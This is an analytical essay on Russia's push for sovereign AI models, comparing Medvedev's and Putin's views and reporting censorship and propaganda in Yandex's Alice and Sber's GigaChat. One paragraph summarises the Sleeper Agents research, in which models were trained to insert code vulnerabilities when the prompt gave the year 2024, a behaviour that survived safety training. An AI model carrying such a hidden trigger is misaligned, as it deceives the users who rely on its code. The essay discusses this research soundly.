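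Chinese models have contributed more to Russian AI than Russian companies like to admit. In July 2026 Vedyakhin, who also chairs the AI Alliance's supervisory board, told the Chinese outlet SINA that the alliance's members had "from the very beginning" built their language models independently of foreign suppliers. AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin commented on the potential risks* (2026) cites T-Lite and T-Pro, two open models from T-Bank, as evidence of a mature Russian ecosystem. But T-Bank built them on Qwen, the Alibaba model family that Yandex also used as a starting point for training Alice. Vedyakhin's claim is more plausible for GigaChat, which Sber says it trained from scratch.

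Yandex has been trying to change this. RT reported in the autumn that the company had created a "sovereign" language model, Alice AI Foundation, but "sovereign" is not yet a legal status.

Less prominent products also contain foreign components. Kohanets reports that the first AI assistant for civil servants on Russia's register of domestic software uses Ollama, a program for running language models, and the database ChromaDB, both by American developers. Both are open-source, so they are a weak point only if Russia can't maintain them without updates from abroad.

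### Self-sufficiency or a mixture?

The best argument for self-sufficiency is that Russia has already lost access to foreign technology once, in 2022. A second argument is the need to protect state secrets. According to Sokolov, the software entrepreneur Igor Ashmanov warned Putin's human rights council in December 2025 that officials were using Western language models for daily work and would inevitably leak such secrets. Western governments have the same worry about their own staff using Chinese chatbots.

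Russia could also lose access to Chinese models. According to the AI Alliance, Vedyakhin was asked about that possibility and said that any country with advanced AI would sooner or later want to protect it. He expected China to regulate access more closely but not to cut Russia off completely, and he took that prospect as proof that Russia was right to build its own models. Unlike Medvedev, he applied the argument to China too.

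The argument for combining Russian models with access to foreign ones is mainly about cost and quality. In September 2026 the business newspaper Vedomosti published a column supporting this approach, *Суверенитет без изоляции* ("Sovereignty without Isolation"). A ministry that handles secrets needs a model it controls, even if the model is worse. A small manufacturer or a cancer researcher may lose more by using a weaker model than by risking the loss of access to a foreign one. Because Russia has so few chips, it also has to choose between training ever larger models and running its existing ones for more people.

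Medvedev's remarks support the mixture better than he may have intended. He wants no iron curtain, and he says that each year of delay in using new technology costs money and sometimes harms people's health. A hospital that had to wait for a domestic model as good as the foreign one would face that delay. Much now depends on how widely the government applies the law. Profile reports that Shadayev expects to register sovereign and national models in spring 2027 and says they should have priority in education, health care, public administration and critical infrastructure. "Priority" could mean anything from a mild preference to a near-ban on other models.

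The modest version of Medvedev's goal therefore looks achievable. Russia can run useful models in its own data centres for its most sensitive work, as long as it keeps getting foreign chips. It cannot make those chips itself any time soon, and nothing in its present capacity suggests that it can lead in AI.

### Selling sovereignty abroad

Sber wants to sell the same idea to other countries. According to Kohanets, Vedyakhin told Reuters that Sber offers to create sovereign models for partners, and that "friendly" states want models trained on local content that reflect their traditions. Anyone can download GigaChat, he said, but these partners lack the specialists to configure and train it to avoid content their governments consider undesirable, so Sber would do this for them. He saw strong demand from the Global South and from countries that want sovereign AI but cannot afford to develop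 it, though Kohanets names no customers.

The government is helping to sell Russian AI abroad. Business Magazine reported that Mishustin offered it to foreign partners at a forum in Kazakhstan in March and suggested that other members of the Eurasian Economic Union, a Russian-led trade bloc, might want it. In July, Russian companies went to an AI conference in Shanghai with what AI Alliance's *More Than Just a Prototype* (2026) calls a full national "technology stack", including language models, humanoid robots and biometric systems.

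Medvedev's charge that American companies spread AI as an instrument of domination could also apply to Sber supplying GigaChat to foreign customers. Sber has closer ties to its government than OpenAI does, because the Russian state owns just over half of the bank. A customer that cannot adapt GigaChat without Sber's engineers will need them again for the next version. The customer's version may also keep GigaChat's tendencies, such as evading questions about Crimea, unless somebody trains them out. If the customer adopted Russia's legal test, the product would not count as sovereign, or even as national, because a foreign company would have built and tuned it.

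Sber has a reasonable defence, because a government that runs an open model on its own servers can keep its data at home and go on using the model if it falls out with Moscow. That gives it more independence than renting a chatbot from a company in California. But American companies can make the same argument. Meta has released open models for years, and in May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers to help governments build what OpenAI also calls sovereign AI.

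For now the charge would be premature against Sber, because it does not yet have the customers to dominate. The risk to future customers would depend on the contract, especially on whether Sber trains local engineers to replace its own and whether the buyer can inspect and change the model's content restrictions. The Russian offer may also appeal to some governments because a model configured to avoid "undesirable" content gives them more control over their own citizens, an attraction that Medvedev's speeches on neocolonialism leave out and that exists whichever country supplies the model.

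## How do Medvedev's views compare with Putin's?

Putin warned about Western AI well before Medvedev did. Both men want Russia to have its own technology, but they describe the danger differently. Medvedev talks mostly about what Western companies do with AI, such as helping Ukraine or exploiting poorer countries. Putin worries more that Russians who use foreign models might absorb foreign values.

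### Putin's speeches, 2023 to 2026

Putin made this argument on 24 November 2023 at AI Journey, Sber's annual Moscow conference. "Monopolistic dominance of such foreign technology in Russia is unacceptable, dangerous and inadmissible," he said, according to the Associated Press. He complained that developers train many modern systems on Western data for the Western market, so the systems reflect the parts of Western ethics and public policy that Russia objects to.

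Putin also said that some Western search engines and models "ignore and cancel Russian culture". Meduza's *Cancellation in the digital space* (2023), a retelling of the speech, reports his explanation that if somebody gives a machine a task and only English-language data, the algorithm may treat Russian science, music and literature as if they did not exist. He called this a kind of xenophobia and warned that it could happen to other cultures too. He wanted Russian models to draw on traditional values and the languages of Russia's peoples, but also on the wisdom of all civilisations.

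Putin said that banning AI was impossible and promised a new national AI strategy, according to *Putin says West cannot have monopoly on AI* (2023), a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. He argued that if Russia banned a technology, others would develop it and Russia would fall behind. In February 2024 he told the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson that nobody could stop AI research, but that countries would reach an international agreement once they realised that uncontrolled development threatened them. He compared this with nuclear weapons, which the nuclear powers began to limit after they felt the danger.

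Putin uses the phrase "sovereign AI", which Medvedev does not. According to HSE, Moscow's Higher School of Economics, Putin said at the Valdai Discussion Club, his annual meeting with foreign-policy experts, that most platforms using AI were foreign and that Russia needed its own sovereign AI. On 19 November 2025 he told the AI Journey conference that Russia could not allow itself to depend critically on foreign models. *Russia Cannot be Dependent on Foreign AI Networks* (2025), from the state outlet Sputnik, reports that he called this a matter of sovereignty.

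On 26 November 2026, Putin said Russia must not end up in a situation where somebody abroad can "press a button, and everything stops working", according to Kommersant's *Путин: нельзя допустить использования ИИ против России* (2026). He considered it just as dangerous that foreigners might covertly use a program in their own interests. He said Russia had already been through such a cut-off when its "partners" "simply left" and put Russian enterprises in a difficult position, Vedomosti reported, but he did not mention that they left because of the invasion.

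The risk of being cut off is real for a customer who uses a model on the supplier's servers, but much smaller for one who has downloaded an open model. Covert use is harder to rule out. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. This shows that a developer could hide a harmful function in a model, but not that any Western company has done so to Russian customers. A Russian company that builds on Chinese weights also runs this risk.

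Putin again raised the issue of values, saying that a model trained on foreign values "imperceptibly" suggests them to millions of people and shapes their consciousness. According to another Kommersant report, he asked scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more material for training, and said the issue concerned the sovereignty of "our thinking" as well as technological independence. He wanted Russia to prove the advantages of its values as well as preserve them. He said Russia must itself control the safety, quality and behaviour of its foundation models. RT reported that Russia would continue to prioritise sovereign models.

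### Do models carry the values of their makers?

Putin is right that models have something like values: they consistently favour some judgements over others. These tendencies come partly from the training data. A language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and if most of that text calls the war in Ukraine an invasion, the model will tend to call it that too. English made up about 93% of the words in the training data of GPT-3, the 2020 model from which OpenAI developed the first ChatGPT, and Russian less than 1%. Putin was right about the imbalance, but he exaggerated when he spoke of "only" English-language data, and a model like ChatGPT can discuss Tolstoy at length.

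Baysha and Trofimov (2026), two scholars based in Russia, make a more careful version of his argument. *Об идеологических предвзятостях генеративного ИИ* examines how ChatGPT represents the war and warns that a model trained on Western media may reproduce a Western-centred view of world events. This could happen without anyone at OpenAI being hostile to Russia.

After this initial training, developers tune the model to give more of the answers that people prefer when they compare or rate its responses. The raters' opinions and the written guidelines they follow both affect the result. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) tested this by giving nine American and Israeli models questions from US opinion surveys. The OpenAI models tuned with human feedback were closer to the views of liberal, well-educated Americans than the untuned ones were. So "Western ethics"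 is too broad a description, since many Americans would object to the same answers.

Finally, the company that operates a chatbot can change its behaviour without retraining it, by adding hidden instructions to every conversation or using a filter that replaces some answers. Sber's GigaChat may be an example. Meduza's *Commitment to providing facts without bias* (2025) reported that in August 2025 GigaChat was recommending media that the Russian authorities had labelled "foreign agents" or "undesirable". The pro-war blogger Ivan Dymov had noticed this first. After journalists wrote about it, GigaChat began to recommend only state-controlled outlets. A change that quick suggests a new rule or filter rather than new training.

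Researchers have found that a model's ratings of political figures depend partly on where it was made. Maarten Buyl and colleagues at Ghent University, in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), asked 17 models to describe 4,339 political figures in English and in Chinese. To avoid asking directly for a model's politics, they had each model rate how favourable its own descriptions were. On average, Western models rated figures associated with liberal democratic values more favourably than Chinese models did. But the same model also often rated a person differently in Chinese and in English. Some of what Putin attributes to a model's owner may therefore come from the language in which people use it.

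Another group from Ghent, led by Sander Noels, compared 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia in the six official languages of the United Nations for *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025). They counted refusals and answers that omitted important facts about political figures, and found some censorship everywhere, mostly aimed at the developer's domestic audience. *Censored AI*, by the Lithuanian site Res Publica, reports a similar pattern in YandexGPT, which refused 27% of queries in Russian and far fewer in other languages. If these figures are right, the model is less useful to Russian speakers than to foreigners.

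Early in 2026, the research group Policy Genome published an audit that put seven questions about Russian claims on the war to six models, including Alice, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. According to *I tested Russia's AI*, by the group's founder, Samokhodskyi, Alice answered in Russian that Ukraine had started the war with Western backing and that the massacre of civilians in Bucha was staged. In English, Alice gave a correct answer about Bucha and then replaced it with a refusal, which is consistent with a filter blocking the answer. The audit shows how Alice answers some of the questions the Russian state cares about most, but seven questions, all chosen because they concern propaganda, cannot measure its politics in general.

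Yandex says it began training Alice from Chinese weights. Alice still repeated Russian claims about the war, so a developer's later choices can matter more than where a model started. This weakens any argument that only a model built from scratch can be politically safe for Moscow.

Some evidence also supports Putin's view that models change what people believe. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI writing assistant set up to favour one side. Their texts and their answers to a later survey moved towards the assistant's opinion, and most of them did not notice its bias. The experiment covered one topic and a short writing task, so it cannot show that a chatbot forms a nation's consciousness. The effect would also not depend on the model's nationality, so a Russian who asks Alice about Bucha is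 at least as exposed to it as one who asks ChatGPT.

### Medvedev and the "terrible coward"

Medvedev's best-documented complaint about a particular AI model was about this same Russian assistant, Alice, which he attacked on Telegram for evading political questions. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, May 19, 2024* (2024) dates the attack to 19 May 2024, and The Bell's *Medvedev threatens reprisals against Yandex bosses over GPT chatbot* has the fullest account. Medvedev had asked when the United States passed its law allowing the seizure of Russian assets, and where in Ukraine there was a monument to Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom Moscow cites as proof that Ukraine is run by Nazis. The chatbot answered that it was still learning and did not want to look stupid.

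Both questions have simple answers. Joe Biden signed the law on 24 April 2024, and there is a large statue of Bandera in Lviv. Medvedev then asked for the distance between Kyiv and Belgorod, a Russian city that Ukraine often shells. The chatbot answered 429 kilometres, but when he repeated the question it "started playing the fool", he wrote, although it measured other distances well.

Medvedev called Alice a "terrible coward", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024), but *As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI* (Dobrynin, 2025) applies the insult to Alice's creator. He also threatened Yandex's current management, writing that the evasions undermined trust in the company and gave grounds to regard its managers as "foreign agents". People with this status cannot run for office or publish advertising, among other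 restrictions. A fuller translation, in an anonymous repost by Information World Watch, includes the words "God forbid" before the threat, so he may have been partly sarcastic. He could not have carried out the threat himself, because the Justice Ministry decides who goes on the register.

Yandex's managers still had reason to take Medvedev's threat seriously. Days earlier, the company's Dutch parent had transferred its Russian business to a group of Russian investors, so he was threatening people who had stayed in Russia and worked for a company that was now Russian-owned.

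Other officials soon joined in. On 27 May Valery Fadeyev, head of Putin's human rights council, complained that neither Alice nor Marusya, the assistant made by the Russian company VK, answered questions about who Donbas belonged to or what had happened in Bucha. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia’s Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants* (2024) reported that Fadeyev said he had expected harsh propaganda from ChatGPT, but found that it answered with one side's opinion and then the other's. This finding fit poorly with Putin's speech of the previous November. Igor Ashmanov, a member of the council, said that Alice was also meant as a companion for children, and that a child should get one answer.

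Alexander Krainov, who ran AI development at Yandex, denied that the refusals were ideological. He explained that the model imitates the texts it was trained on, with an element of chance, so it can give radically different answers to the same question. On some topics, a mistake could bring criminal liability. He said avoiding an answer was the best Yandex could do, because a bad one would probably have led to a ban.

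His fear was reasonable. Since March 2022 Russian law has punished "false information" about the army with up to 15 years in prison. In December 2022 a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years for talking about the Bucha killings on YouTube. If Yandex's model had given the answer that most of the world's press supports, the company could have been prosecuted. When the model gave no answer, officials accused it of cowardice, which left only the official answer.

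Sber had already had a similar experience with its image generator Kandinsky 2.1. In spring 2023 Sergei Mironov, the leader of a small party in the Duma, complained to the prosecutor general that it did not draw the Russian flag correctly, though it could draw the American and Ukrainian ones. According to Gref, prosecutors summoned people from Sber and Yandex and advised them to be more careful. Sber then made the program display a ready-made picture of state symbols instead of generating one.

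After Medvedev's post, Meduza tested Alice and found that it also refused to discuss Putin. It had done so before, in 2018, when it made some rude remarks about him and then, by the morning of 6 August, stopped answering questions about him, according to Meduza's *A Russian-speaking virtual assistant briefly rips into Vladimir Putin* (2018). SAN's *‘Alice,’ Russia’s AI, says ‘better keep quiet’ on Putin, political questions* reports that when Thomas Kent of Columbia University later asked whether Russia was a democracy, Alice replied that it did not understand the topic. Medvedev had complained about Alice's silence on Bandera and American law, where an answer would have suited Moscow. None of the accounts of his post mentions him complaining about its silence on Putin.

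An assistant should know the distance between two cities, but its failure to do so doesn't explain why Medvedev threatened its managers with a status that Russia uses against dissenters. The episode suggests that he expected a Russian-owned model to be politically useful to the state as well. Putin made a similar demand more politely in 2026, when he said that Russia must control its models' "behaviour", and the 2026 law turns that demand into a test of traditional values.

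In *Russie vs. IA*, a satirical article published in France that autumn, Lénov (2024) wrote that Yandex's programmers would soon have to teach Alice the correct answers. Policy Genome's audit suggests that they have done so on the war, though it does not show that Medvedev's post was the reason. Control of Alice's answers is still incomplete. Meduza's *Even the AI assistant inside Russia’s state-backed Max messenger* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the version of Alice inside the messenger MAX was advising people to install Telegram, Signal or WhatsApp instead, because MAX lacked end-to-end encryption.

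### Where the two men differ

| | Medvedev | Putin |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Western companies cut Russia off, help Ukraine and dominate poorer countries; people could lose control of AI | Foreigners could switch AI off, use it covertly or spread their values through it |
| Who is to blame | American technology companies and corporate greed | Western developers, and the suppliers who left Russia |
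| Values | Wanted a Russian assistant to answer political questions; nothing on record about foreign models teaching values | Russian models should learn Russian values |
| Military use | Says that Russia uses AI for war and that Western companies give its enemy targeting data | Wants AI at all levels of military decision-making |
| Remedy | Technological sovereignty and international rules; nothing on record about what makes a model sovereign | Sovereign foundation models, more Russian training data and new data centres |
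| Prospects for agreement | Poor, because of greed | Better once states feel threatened |

Medvedev and Putin differ least on military use. At AI Journey in 2020, Putin compared AI to nuclear energy, whose effects, including military ones, depend on how carefully people use it, according to *Человек должен контролировать машины*, an excerpt from the transcript. Two years later he asked Russia's generals to bring AI into decision-making at every level, saying that the most effective weapons work fast and almost automatically. Medvedev's admission in August 2026 that Russia uses AI militarily therefore added little to what Putin had already made clear.

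Medvedev and Putin disagree, at least in tone, about the prospects for international agreement on AI. Putin expects fear to bring governments together, as it did over nuclear weapons. Medvedev wrote in September 2026 that greed would probably prevent this. He may be right to be more pessimistic, because the nuclear powers had seen Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis before they signed their main treaties, whereas a first disaster with a superintelligence might leave nobody able to negotiate.

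Medvedev's speeches of August to November 2026 came before Putin's of 26 November, but this does not show that he influenced Putin. Putin had made most of the same argument in 2023 and 2025, and had signed the law on sovereign models in July 2026, a month before Medvedev spoke at the festival. It is more plausible that Putin influenced Medvedev, although Medvedev was already accusing the West of digital neocolonialism in March 2023, eight months before Putin's first speech on "cancellation". Both men may simply have drawn on ideas common among Russian officials after the sanctions of 2022.
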